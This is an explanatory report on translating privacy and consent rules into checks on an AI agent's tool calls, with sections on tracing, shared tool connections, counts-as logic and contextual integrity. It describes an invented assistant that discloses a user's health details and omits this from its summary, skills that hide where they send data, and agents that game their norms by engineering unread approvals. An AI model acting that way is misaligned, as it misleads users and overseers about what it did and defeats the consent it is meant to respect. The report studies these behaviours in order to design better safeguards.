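# Turning policy terms such as privacy and consent into checks on an AI agent's tool use

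## Background: how agents act and how their rules are worded

A language-model agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can read a calendar, search a database, book an appointment or send an email, usually on behalf of one person and through that person's accounts. Lawmakers, companies and users write rules for these systems in policy terms, which are words such as privacy, consent, purpose or personal data that name a normative or legal status. At each step, however, an agent just sends a structured request to another program and gets something back. Checking these requests against the rules requires working out which requests, with which contents, breach privacy or fall within someone's consent, and then building software that can tell the difference.

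Privacy engineers faced this problem in databases and phone apps long before language models. Agents make it harder because the model chooses its steps as it goes, instead of following a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance.

### Tools, tool calls and traces

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research, describes an agent as a model in a loop. Given a goal, the model chooses an action, takes it, observes the result and repeats until it has finished. It acts through tools, which are functions in outside software that a developer makes available to it. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. For example, a weather tool's schema might have one required text field for the location. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing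 the tool's name (`get_weather`) and its arguments (a location of "New York").

The model only writes a request to use a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application extracts the arguments from the request, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool.

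Ordinary code usually runs between a model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. Developers can often add a gate there, which is code that allows, blocks or edits the call before it takes effect. They cannot always do this, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the developer's application receives anything. The agent loop also affects privacy. Each new request to the model includes the earlier tool results, so a calendar entry that the agent read at the first step is still in the model's input when it writes an email at the fourth.

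A trace is the ordered record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results, and events such as consent given or withdrawn. Even short runs produce long traces. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's own trace viewer, describes a recorded turn of 97 seconds with 10 tool calls and 11 model responses, divided among a main agent and two helper agents that it started. A user who reads only the closing message sees very little of this record. The viewer sorts steps into agents, model responses and tool calls, with no separate category for consent. A user's "yes, go ahead" therefore appears in the text of a message, and a developer who wants to check consent afterwards has to record it as a separate event.

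### Shared connections and third-party skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to models. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the target date for the next is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol Blog). A program that offers tools is a server, and the application that contains the model is the host. The host can request a list of tools and their schemas from any connected server. An assistant can therefore gain access to a clinic's booking tool even if the assistant's developer wrote no code for clinics.

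The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the context it needs, which keeps a weather service from reading the whole chat. But this separation does not limit what the model writes into a tool call's arguments. If a tool's schema has a free-text field for notes, the model can send anything from the conversation to the server in that field.

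Servers may also attach annotations describing how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, requires an application to treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server, since an annotation is only a claim by whoever wrote it. Most of the safeguards on the application's side are recommendations. Applications should let a human deny a call, show the inputs before sending them, keep a log for audit, and ask the user to confirm "sensitive operations". The specification uses the policy term "sensitive" but leaves developers to decide which operations it covers.

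Skills give an agent new behaviour as well as new connections. A skill is a folder containing a document of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to guide it through a kind of task. Anthropic published the format as an open specification, and community marketplaces now let outsiders publish skills, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). *Context Matters* (2026) counted 238,180 distinct skills across three marketplaces and GitHub.

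Installing a skill amounts to copying its folder. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill then operates with the files, network access and credentials the agent already holds. The skill's author may list tools in the document's header. In at least one major agent, this list removes confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available, so it loosens controls even though it looks like a permission system. Of 6,061 marketplace listings with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what their contents could do.

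Skills can create privacy problems without bad intent. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) examined skills that do the job they advertise. Its automated audit flagged a potential violation in 307 of 563 public skills that handled personal data. One skill, which was advertised as letting users talk to their Apple Health data, contained instructions to send health questions to an outside service that its description did not identify. The overall share should be treated with some caution because the audit reads a skill's files without running them and relies on a language model for most of its verdicts. Those verdicts matched human annotators on 83.2% of the items that could be settled, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The Apple Health example can be checked without the audit, since anyone can read the instruction in the skill's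 file.

### Four boundaries

In a single run, data can cross a boundary at four points:

- User to agent: what the person types, uploads or has stored in a profile.
- Agent to tool: the arguments of a tool call, including any database query the model writes.
- Tool to agent: the result, which often holds more than the task needed.
- Agent to recipient: whatever reaches a person or organisation at the far end, such as the addressee of an email.

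One tool call can cross two of these. When an agent sends an email, the text goes to the email service and then to the addressee. A gate that checks only whether the email service is an approved tool will allow the message no matter who the addressee is.

With a chatbot, a developer could enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the answer before the user saw it. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this single checkpoint, and they list six channels through which information can leak: queries, retrieved results, tool arguments, messages to other agents, stored memory and the final answer. All six fit the four boundaries if memory counts as a tool that the agent writes to and later reads from. Anthropic's list of tools includes memory. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of thirty experts, points out that a human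 supervisor may also see only the final output when the event that mattered happened in an earlier tool call or delegated subtask, and that another company may hold the logs.

### Who writes the rules, and why the wording is general

Some of the rules come from law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that control personal data to comply with principles such as lawfulness, fairness and transparency, and to be able to show that they do. The EU AI Act adds duties of record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Jenkins and colleagues stress that these laws assign duties to roles, such as provider or deployer, and that these roles are hard to assign when an agent combines one company's model, another's tools and a third party's skill.

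Rules also come from the policies of the company that trains the model and the company that deploys it. The developer of a particular product then adds instructions, and so does the user. When instructions conflict, the model needs an order of precedence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for its models, describes a chain of command in which every policy and instruction has an authority level and the higher one should prevail. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, separates the people whose instructions the model should give weight to, mainly developers and users, from third parties, whose interests still count. This distinction matters for privacy because much of the personal data in anyone's inbox or calendar is about third parties.

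Rules from all these sources tend to use general words, for decent reasons. Lawmakers write for technology that does not exist yet. OpenAI compares its rules to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings and clarifications. A rule written as a list of tools would also quickly become outdated, because an MCP server may change the tools it offers at any time. If a new booking tool replaces one that a rule bans by name, that rule does not cover the new tool, but a general ban on breaching privacy still does.

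Askell and colleagues acknowledge that general guidance has drawbacks. Clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement adapts to such situations but is harder to evaluate. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement and keeps firm rules for certain cases, such as those where errors would be severe. OpenAI expects ambiguity to become a bigger problem as models act more on their own. That seems right for privacy in particular, because an agent can correct a vague answer about someone's health in its next message but cannot recall an email it has sent about it.

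A rule can forbid breaches of privacy, but a tool's name doesn't show whether a call would be one. A check receives the tool name and some arguments, most of them plain text, and nothing in that format marks one string as a medical fact and another as a street name. Emailing the same sentence may breach the rule with one recipient and comply with it for another. This problem arises in practice in a draft MCP extension for transferring files. The host asks the user before sending a file, but when no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer may go ahead, so someone must already have written that policy in a form that software can apply.

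### The clinic example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A woman's AI agent has access to her calendar, location and email. She tells it that her back is bad again, and asks it to book a physiotherapy appointment for Thursday morning and tell her team lead she will be late. The agent must follow two rules, "protect the user's privacy" and "do not share health information without consent". The agent makes four tool calls.

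| Step | Tool call | What the agent sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `calendar.list_events` | The dates of the current week | 14 entries, of which the task needs 1 |
| 2 | `location.get_current` | Nothing | Her coordinates |
| 3 | `clinic.book_appointment` | 6 fields, of which the schema requires 4 | A confirmed slot on Thursday at 9:00 |
| 4 | `email.send` | One message to the team lead | Confirmation of delivery |

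The calendar entry that the task needs is Thursday's team meeting. The other 13 include an appointment at her bank and a friend's hospital visit. The assistant reads her location to find the nearest branch of the clinic, though she never mentioned where she was. The clinic's schema requires a name, a telephone number, a time slot and a type of treatment. The assistant also fills in two optional fields, her home address and a note about recurring back pain. The fourth call looks like this:

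```json
{
  "name": "email.send",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "team.lead@example.com",
    "subject": "Late on Thursday",
    "body": "She will be in at about 10:30, after a physiotherapy appointment."
  }
}
```

The assistant then tells the user that the appointment is booked and that her team lead knows she will be late. Both statements are true, but the message omits that the email gave the reason for her absence, so someone who judged the run by the message alone would find nothing wrong.

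It is debatable whether the email broke the second rule. She asked the assistant to send a message about being late and mentioned the physiotherapy in the same request, but she did not ask it to pass on the reason. Blocking `email.send` would prevent the disclosure, but it would also stop the assistant from completing half the task. The first rule is even harder to apply because it could be relevant to any of the four calls.

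Each of the following sections applies one step to this trace. The first step is to define the terms using counts-as rules, which give a concrete fact an abstract status in a given context. For example, signing a certain form counts as consent. The next step is to state the rules precisely enough to test, with help from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is respected when flows of information fit the norms of their setting. The data and tools then need labels from the policy's vocabulary, so that software can recognise "physiotherapy" as health information. After that, a gate or the model's own judgement has to enforce the rules during the run, and an auditor has to compare what the agent did with what the policy allowed.

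## Deciding which concrete acts count as consent or as a privacy breach

No agent has a tool called `breach_privacy`, so somebody has to decide which tool calls breach privacy. Grossi and Dignum's *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions* makes a similar point about a ban on age discrimination. A logician can write the ban as a formula that forbids the action "discriminate", but the software agents under the ban are very unlikely to have an action of that name, so a program that looks for it will find nothing. Somebody has to decide which of the agents' actions amount to discrimination. Likewise, a trace may contain a ticked box, a signed form or the words "yes, go ahead", and somebody has to decide which of these count as consent.

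### Brute facts, institutional facts and two kinds of rule

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts. Brute facts, such as the distance from the Earth to the sun, hold whatever people think. Institutional facts exist only within human institutions, so a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only where money exists. They can still be objective, and a shopkeeper who thinks a genuine banknote is worthless paper is wrong. A streak of ink on a page is a brute fact, but its status as a signature, and the signature's status as consent to an operation, are institutional facts that nobody could discover by examining the ink.

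Searle also distinguishes between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern something that people could do without the rule, as "drive on the right" governs driving. Constitutive rules make an activity or status possible, as the rules of chess do for checkmate. They typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which is the form of the counts-as rules in this report. "Do not share health information without consent" is regulative, and nobody can apply it until constitutive rules have settled what counts as health information, sharing and consent.

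Philosophers disagree about whether constitutive rules are a separate kind. Hindriks and Guala argued in 2014 that they reduce to regulative ones, and Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replied that the reduction is mistaken. *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* defends a middle position, in which the distinction is linguistic but constitutive rules still make an underlying reality explicit. Software developers face a practical version of this dispute. A developer could replace "consent" with "signed form 32" throughout a hospital's policy, but if a second hospital took consent in another way, somebody would have to edit every rule that mentioned the form. If the policy kept the abstract term, they would only have to change the link between "consent" and the act that counts as consent. That is a good enough reason to keep the term, whoever is right about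 the philosophy.

Two points from this literature help avoid common mistakes in software. Searle observes that a counts-as rule may stop being true when one description is replaced by another that picks out the same things. Even if a clinic prints all its consent forms, and nothing else, on blue paper, it does not follow that signing blue paper counts as consent. A program that infers consent from the presence of a file in a certain folder makes this kind of substitution. In an exchange with Searle about whether a blip on a computer disk can be money, Barry Smith objected that the blip only represents money, and that Searle had confused a record of something with the thing itself. The same objection applies to a database field reading `consent: true`, which only records that someone consented and may be wrong or out of date.

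### Levels of abstractness and translation rules

Grossi and Dignum build their account on two pieces of legislation. Dutch rules on police registers allow a register of severe crime to hold personal data only about suspects and certain other groups. A separate model regulation lists the only kinds of data the register may contain, such as financial and corporate data and data about nationality. The register may hold more about a suspect than about someone only indirectly connected with a crime. The other example is Spanish law on organ transplants, which requires a living donor to consent before the operation. Signing form 32 counts as consent in that setting but might mean nothing elsewhere.

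In both cases a general norm (a rule about what ought to be the case) sits above facts that a clerk or program can handle directly. Grossi and Dignum call these levels of abstractness. "This field contains a nationality" holds at a concrete level and "this is a personal datum" at a more abstract one. The ordering is partial: the levels of two hospitals may both lie below national law without either lying above the other. Translation rules, which are counts-as rules between levels, connect them:

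$$\Box_i A \leadsto \Box_j B \qquad (i < j)$$

This means that if A holds at level *i*, then B normally holds at the more abstract level *j*. The reasoning for the police register takes four steps.

1. An entry contains the nationality of a suspect.
2. A translation rule makes data about nationality count as personal data.
3. The abstract norm permits the register to include personal data about suspects.
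4. The register may therefore include the entry.

Strictly, "suspect" needs its own translation rule, because in this logic a fact at one level does not automatically hold at another. Anyone building such a mapping is likely to find similar gaps, where the same word appears in the policy and the database but nobody has written down a rule connecting the two uses.

Different institutions can also supply the links. Spanish hospitals must check that a living donor is of legal age, and under national law, being eighteen counts as being of legal age. Grossi and Dignum imagine a hospital in Valencia that inherits this link and adds only a lower one that it can check, from what an identity document shows to being eighteen.

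Grossi and Dignum (2004), in *Abstract and Concrete Norms in Institutions*, distinguish two ways a classification can affect how a norm applies. It may satisfy the norm's condition, as being eighteen helps to trigger the permission to remove an organ. It may also be a way of complying with the norm, as signing form 32 fulfils the requirement to consent. If the form is the only way to consent, signing it becomes obligatory too. An agent's developer needs both kinds of link, because a check has to detect when a duty arises and when the agent has met it.

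### Why the rules need exceptions

Someone who signs form 32 under threat has not consented. This is hard to express in ordinary logic, where adding facts never cancels a conclusion. If signing implied consent, signing under threat would imply it too. Grossi and Dignum therefore make their translation rules defeasible, meaning that further facts can cancel the conclusion. Each rule is a default that lets a program conclude B from A as long as B does not contradict anything else established at that level.

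When two default rules conflict, the more specific one takes precedence. "Signing under threat does not count as consent" overrides "signing counts as consent" because every case of signing under threat is also a case of signing. This method works only when one rule's cases all fall within the other's. If a patient has signed the form but also refused aloud, a rule that signing counts as consent conflicts with a rule that refusing aloud does not, and neither is more specific. The system then needs another tie-breaker, such as which rule has higher authority or which is newer, and these tie-breakers may also conflict.

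Defaults also have a drawback that matters more for agents than for hospitals. A program draws the default conclusion unless an exception is on record, so it treats an unrecorded threat as no threat. A nurse might notice that a patient is frightened, but a gate can check only the fields that someone chose to log.

The logic accepts any pairing of a concrete act with an abstract term. Grossi and Dignum acknowledge that nothing in their system stops someone from declaring that wearing a red hat counts as consent to organ donation, or that the daily temperature is a personal datum. They hoped to rule out such links with formal descriptions of the concepts involved. A developer could add "opening the app counts as consent to share health information", and every later step of reasoning would still be valid. Legal conditions on consent exclude some of these links, but the logic does not supply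 those conditions. A proof that an agent complied with its rules is therefore reliable only to the extent that the counts-as rules behind it are.

### Why the links depend on context

In *Ontological Aspects in the Implementation of Norms in Agent-Based Electronic Institutions*, Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues follow two items of data through several European settings under the 1995 data protection directive, which preceded the GDPR.

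| Setting | Blood type | Race |
|---|---|---|
| General EU rule | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Dutch police file on a suspect | Allowed if relevant | Allowed if relevant |
| Hospital record | Usually allowed | Allowed only for illnesses closely related to race |
| Spanish organ allocation | Allowed | Forbidden |

They argue that institutions can disagree about what personal data are while sharing the duties that attach to personal data. The table supports a slightly narrower claim, because blood type is personal data in every row and the rows differ on whether the institution may hold it. A developer still can't rely on a single list of "sensitive fields", since it would be wrong in at least one of the four settings.

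If developers set all the links before a system runs, the links fail whenever the context changes during use. Grossi and colleagues imagine a personal agent that visits one organisation after another to check what each holds about its user, and that must apply a different classification at each. Context can also change within one run. Suppose the woman in the clinic example writes "don't mention the physio" after the assistant has made the booking. Her first request has not changed, but it can no longer count as consent to mention the treatment. To handle such changes, a check must take context as an input and retest each link when a relevant fact changes.

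*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) also treats changes to the rules themselves as a counts-as matter. A government's vote for a change counts as enacting it if the rules in force at the time give the vote that effect. The same framework checks whether lower-level rules comply with higher-level ones, with EU data retention law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights as a case study, and searches for the smallest edits that would restore compliance. Few agent developers need the full framework, but they do need rules for changing rules, so a configuration file that maps acts to consent should come with a rule about who may edit it.

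### Three readings of "counts as", and why a violation takes two links

"Counts as" has at least three meanings in the logic of norms. The weakest is plain classification, where everything that is X within the context is also Y, as physiotherapy is a medical treatment. A stricter meaning adds that the classification holds because of the context and would not hold everywhere, as with form 32 and consent. In the strictest meaning, the institution has laid down a rule that gives X the status of Y.

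The difference affects whether rules can be chained. Plain classifications within one context can be chained, so if all X are Y and all Y are Z, then all X are Z. The stricter readings do not chain in general. Adopting two rules does not mean that a hospital has adopted a third, even if the third would be a sensible consequence of them. Chaining across contexts is even less reliable. Signing form 32 counts as consent under Spanish transplant law, and consent may count as permission to print a photograph under a newspaper's policy, but a donor's signature does not let the newspaper print anything.

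Developers often restate prohibitions as counts-as rules. In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining duties in terms of violations, so that "do not do A" becomes "doing A counts as a violation". A program can then check for violations as it would for any other fact. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system that works this way for agents that learn by trial and error. Each state the agent reaches carries descriptive labels, constitutive norms determine whether those labels amount to a violation, and the agent adjusts its behaviour in response.

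Using two rules to decide whether emailing a team lead about physiotherapy is a violation is safer than using one rule that declares it a violation directly. The first rule establishes that the email shares health information, and the second that sharing health information without consent is a violation. The program stores the first rule's conclusion and applies the second rule to it, so each rule keeps its own context and exceptions. An auditor who disagrees with the verdict can then see whether the mistake was in the reading of the email or in the policy.

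### Open texture: why no list of cases is complete

However carefully someone writes these links, they will not settle every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *Porosität*, or porosity, in the 1940s. William Kneale suggested the English name, "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the view that a statement is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it. As Margalit summarises the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can imagine every situation in advance. Waismann's examples, several of which Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart*, include a cat that grows to a gigantic size. People who had always used the word "cat" without trouble would not know whether it still applied.

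A vague word such as "tall" already has borderline cases, whereas an open-textured word such as "cat" is precise enough until a strange animal appears. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into law, where his best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Similarly, a list of consenting acts written with human users in mind might include clicking "I agree", but the list's author may never have considered an agent that clicks the button while its user is asleep.

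Testing cannot remove this problem, because a test suite is also a list of cases that someone thought of. A developer can still decide in advance whether the gate will block the call, allow it or ask the user when no rule clearly applies.

### Three ways to fix a term

A closed list takes the least effort. The Dutch model regulation uses one to limit what the register may contain. Anyone can check an entry against the list, and two checkers will agree. A list of permitted data blocks harmless items that its author forgot, while a list of forbidden data lets forgotten harmful items through. For example, the clinic email would pass a gate that searches for "diagnosis", "medication" and "blood type", because it contains none of those terms.

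A rule with exceptions covers more cases with fewer entries and can deal with signatures given under threat. It takes more work to write and maintain, because someone has to foresee the exceptions, rank them and make sure that the trace records the facts they depend on. Exceptions may need exceptions of their own. An agent can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for agents that game their norms, and his experiments include cases in which the agent itself creates the circumstance that defeats the norm. An assistant that may share anything its user has approved could learn to ask in a way that gets people to approve without reading.

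A person or a model judging each case can adapt to unforeseen cases, but their judgements are harder to check, a trade-off Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for Claude. A model's verdicts may also differ from a person's, as they did in the skill audit described earlier. A person is slow and may be no more consistent than a model.

Most systems will probably need all three. A list can handle common, clear cases, such as a field named `blood_type`. Rules with exceptions cover the known complications, and judgement covers the rest. If the system logs each judgement with its reason, the developer can turn recurring cases into rules.

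### Three rules for the clinic example

In the clinic example, the assistant emailed the team lead that the user would arrive at about 10:30 "after a physiotherapy appointment". The context is an assistant acting for its user at her workplace. Three counts-as rules, one exception and one violation rule are enough to decide whether the email was a violation.

```text
R1   The text names a treatment the user is having
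     -> counts as health information about her

R2   email.send carries health information to anyone
     except the user or the clinic
     -> counts as sharing health information

R3   The user asks for a message and mentions a detail
     in the same request
     -> counts as consent to share that detail

R3x  As R3, but the detail is health information that
     she did not ask to have passed on
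     -> does not count as consent

V    Sharing health information without consent
     -> counts as a violation
```

The body of the email mentions physiotherapy, so by R1 it contains health information. The recipient is her team lead, so by R2 the call shares that information. She mentioned the appointment in the same request as the message, which would count as consent under R3 alone. But R3x also applies, and it defeats R3 because it is more specific, with all of R3's conditions plus another. No other rule establishes consent, so the email is a violation under V.

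Without R3x, the same email complies. The question of whether she had agreed to this disclosure is now whether to include R3x in the rules, and the answer cannot be deduced. The person who writes the rules, or the model that drafts them from the policy's text, has to choose. Including R3x seems better here because leaving out the reason does her no harm. If the body is just "She will be in at about 10:30", R1 does not apply, so there is no violation, and the team lead still learns what she needs to know.

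R3x also requires a judgement. Whether the reason is something she "did not ask to have passed on" depends on how one reads her request, and no field in the tool call contains the answer. R1 has a gap. If the assistant had written "Her back is bad again, so she will be late", the email would have revealed a health problem without naming any treatment, and the rules would have let it through. Adding "or a symptom" to R1 closes that gap, but an email that gives only the clinic's address as her location on Thursday morning would still get through.

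## Stating privacy as a rule about information flows

The counts-as rules for the clinic email cover only that disclosure. Contextual integrity is a general framework for writing such rules by specifying who sends what information to whom, about whom, and on what condition.

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed the theory of contextual integrity to account for what people felt new information technology was threatening. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) states it as four theses. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. A complete norm specifies five parameters. Finally, the norms themselves are open to ethical evaluation, so an established custom may be wrong.

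### Five parameters and a context

A full description of an information flow gives a value for each of these:

- Sender: who passes the information on.
- Recipient: who gets it.
- Subject: whom it is about.
- Information type: what kind of information it is, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary.
- Transmission principle: the condition under which it flows, such as consent, confidentiality, notice, a legal duty or a sale.

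The values come from a context, which is a social sphere such as healthcare, education or work, with its own roles, activities, purposes and values. The sender is therefore a role, such as "a physician" or "a friend", rather than a named individual. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places. Two doctors discussing house prices in a hospital corridor are not in the healthcare context. For the same reason, software cannot determine the context from the tool or the account. A message from a work address to a colleague who is also a close friend could belong to either sphere.

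Each context has norms about who may pass on what information. These norms may be laws, professional codes or unwritten customs. People who tell a friend about their troubled marriage expect the friend not to repeat the details, and people don't ask colleagues about their salaries. But the US tax authority requires people to reveal their earnings, and Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in this because the flow is appropriate.

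Leaving out a parameter can hide what has changed. A street camera captures the same people and the same type of information that a passer-by could see, but the people on the street can no longer see who is watching them. This removes a transmission principle, reciprocity, which defenders of the camera may overlook when they argue that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum also cites two large surveys in which respondents judged short invented scenarios and interpreted descriptions differently when a parameter was missing. She does allow shortcuts in closed settings. For example, the designer of an app for use only among friends might reasonably make consent the only transmission principle throughout.

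### Secrecy and control

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote two older definitions that compete with this one. Ruth Gavison defined privacy as a limitation on other people's access to a person, and Charles Fried as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

If privacy means secrecy or limited access, every flow of information reduces it, and booking the physiotherapy appointment would mean trading privacy for treatment. Nissenbaum thinks this definition weakens the case for privacy, because people would have to give it up repeatedly for things they reasonably want. On her account, the patient loses no privacy by telling a clinic about her back. Nissenbaum also does not equate privacy with data minimisation, the rule of using no more personal data than the purpose requires.

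The control view underlies the notices and "I agree" buttons on most websites. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes notice-and-consent as the fallback approach in the United States despite its weaknesses. In contextual integrity, consent is one transmission principle among many. For example, a doctor may have to report a contagious disease whether or not the patient agrees. Consent can also be insufficient. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people objected to the company receiving Facebook data as well as to the missing consent.

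Developers still rely on both older views in the controls they put on agents. A list of forbidden words checks the information type, and a pop-up asking the user to approve each call checks one transmission principle. Either can work when the other parameters hardly vary, which is rarely true of an assistant with access to someone's whole inbox.

### When the norm itself is in question

A flow that breaks an established norm is, for Nissenbaum, only a violation on first appearance. The analyst next compares the old practice with the new one on three levels:

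1. The interests of the people affected, including who gains and who loses.
2. Ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech.
3. The purposes and values of the context.

The third level is distinctive because it considers the purpose of the setting. If we weigh only interests, an employer's wish to hire healthy staff counts against a patient's wish for secrecy, and either could prevail. The purpose of healthcare adds an argument for secrecy, because patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. That purpose can also count against the patient's wish, as it does with contagious disease.

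Suppose staff in the user's office customarily tell their managers why they are late. An assistant that passed on the medical reason would be following this norm. It is less clear that the norm deserves to be followed, since an employee who discloses a recurring health problem risks losing later opportunities.

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms because they usually reflect a settled compromise. She admits that critics may call this naive, since practices can also become established because they suit the powerful. She no longer assumes that every new practice has an older one to compare it with, which helps when analysing agents. Software that reads 14 calendar entries to find one meeting has no obvious precedent, but an analyst can still map the flow and go through the three levels.

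### The logic of 2006

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, (2006) turned part of the theory into a logic that a computer can check. Their model contains parties (people or organisations) who hold roles, each belonging to one context. Parties send messages containing attributes (types of information), each belonging to some subject. The model tracks what each party knows, and a recipient's knowledge grows with each message. The model's traces record these states of knowledge as well as the actions.

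Norms are either positive, permitting a flow if a condition holds, or negative, permitting it only if a condition holds. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of each from HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy. The positive norm lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. The negative norm requires the hospital to get the patient's authorisation before disclosing psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. Both norms apply to psychotherapy notes, since these are a kind of health information.

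The main formula says how the norms of a context *c* combine:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall p_1,p_2,q,m,t.\;\big(\mathrm{incontext}(p_1,c)\wedge\mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)\wedge\mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)\big)\rightarrow\Big(\bigvee_i\varphi_i^{+}\wedge\bigwedge_j\varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

- $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\forall$ means "for all", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\rightarrow$ means "if … then".
- $p_1$ is the sender, $p_2$ the recipient, $q$ the subject, $m$ the message and $t$ the attribute.
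- $\mathrm{incontext}(p_1,c)$ means that the sender is acting in context *c*, $\mathrm{send}(p_1,p_2,m)$ that the sender sends the message to the recipient, and $\mathrm{contains}(m,q,t)$ that the message includes attribute *t* of subject *q*.
- The $\varphi_i^{+}$ are the positive norms and the $\varphi_j^{-}$ the negative ones. The large $\bigvee$ requires at least one of the positive norms to hold, and the large $\bigwedge$ requires all of the negative ones.

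Whenever someone sends a message, each piece of personal information in it needs at least one norm that permits it and must satisfy every norm that restricts it (a negative norm). If even one negative norm is not satisfied, the message is forbidden, however many norms permit it. DeYoung and colleagues later found that this precedence matched the intent of the two laws they formalised.

The formula is stricter than Nissenbaum's theory in that it forbids, by default, any flow that no positive norm covers. Nissenbaum accepts flows that conform to the norms "or at least do not contravene" them. If nobody had written a norm about drinks, for example, the formula would block the assistant from telling a colleague that the user prefers tea.

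### A clause of financial law

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) governs what US financial institutions do with their customers' data. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, uses one of its requirements to show how closely legal language can follow the five parameters. An institution that shares a consumer's non-public personal information with a non-affiliated company must notify the consumer, either before or after. As a negative norm, this becomes:

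$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{inrole}(p_1,\textit{institution})\wedge\mathrm{inrole}(p_2,\textit{non-affiliate})\wedge\mathrm{inrole}(q,\textit{consumer})\wedge(t\in\textit{npi})\\&\quad\rightarrow\;\mathbf{P}\,\mathrm{send}(p_1,q,\textit{notice})\;\vee\;\mathbf{F}\,\mathrm{send}(p_1,q,\textit{notice})\end{aligned}$$

$\mathrm{inrole}$ assigns a party to a role, $t\in\textit{npi}$ means that the attribute is non-public personal information, and $\vee$ means "or". $\mathbf{P}$ means "at some earlier time" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later time". The first line specifies the sender, recipient, subject and information type, and the second is the transmission principle.

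A requirement to send a notice "later" is hard to check. At the time of the disclosure, a gate cannot determine whether the institution will send the notice. And because $\mathbf{F}$ sets no deadline, no finite log can prove a breach, since the notice might still be sent after the log ends. The 2010 version of the logic can refer to clock times, so it can express deadlines such as the one for the yearly privacy notice that the same Act requires. Conditions on the past are easier to check. For example, another GLBA clause requires the institution to offer an opt-out before it first discloses the data, and a program can search the trace for that offer.

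Barth and colleagues define two tests of an action to deal with future duties. An action weakly complies if it meets every condition that applies now, given the history so far, and leaves the rest as duties for later. It strongly complies if the parties also have some way of carrying on that fulfils all those duties. Suppose a bank has a second rule that it must never again contact a customer who has closed an account. The bank then shares a former customer's data, intending to send the notice next week. The disclosure weakly complies, because the notice is a duty for later, but it does not strongly comply, because the bank cannot send the notice without breaking its other rule. Checking strong compliance takes more computation, since the software has to check possible futures, but a gate that checks only weak compliance can let an agent reach a point where every next step breaks a rule.

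### What earlier policy languages leave out

Role-based access control (RBAC), the usual method in company software, attaches permissions to roles, so that a nurse may open patient records and a receptionist may not. RBAC controls who can open a record, but it doesn't restrict whom the nurse tells about it afterward.

P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, let websites publish their data practices in a form that browsers could read. EPAL, the Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language, let a company state which staff could use which data for which purposes. Both were designed around one organisation and the people whose data it holds. Barth and colleagues' norms also cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the subject and the users of the data did before or must do afterwards. A rule needs to specify the subject because one entry in the user's calendar concerns a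 friend's hospital visit, which a rule about "the user's health data" would not cover. EPAL can attach an obligation such as "notify the customer" to a permission, but the obligation is only a label for other software to act on, so EPAL cannot check whether anyone could still fulfil it.

P3P and EPAL have a separate place for purpose, which the 2006 norms lack. HIPAA refers to purposes constantly, and DeYoung and colleagues had to add them. Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded".

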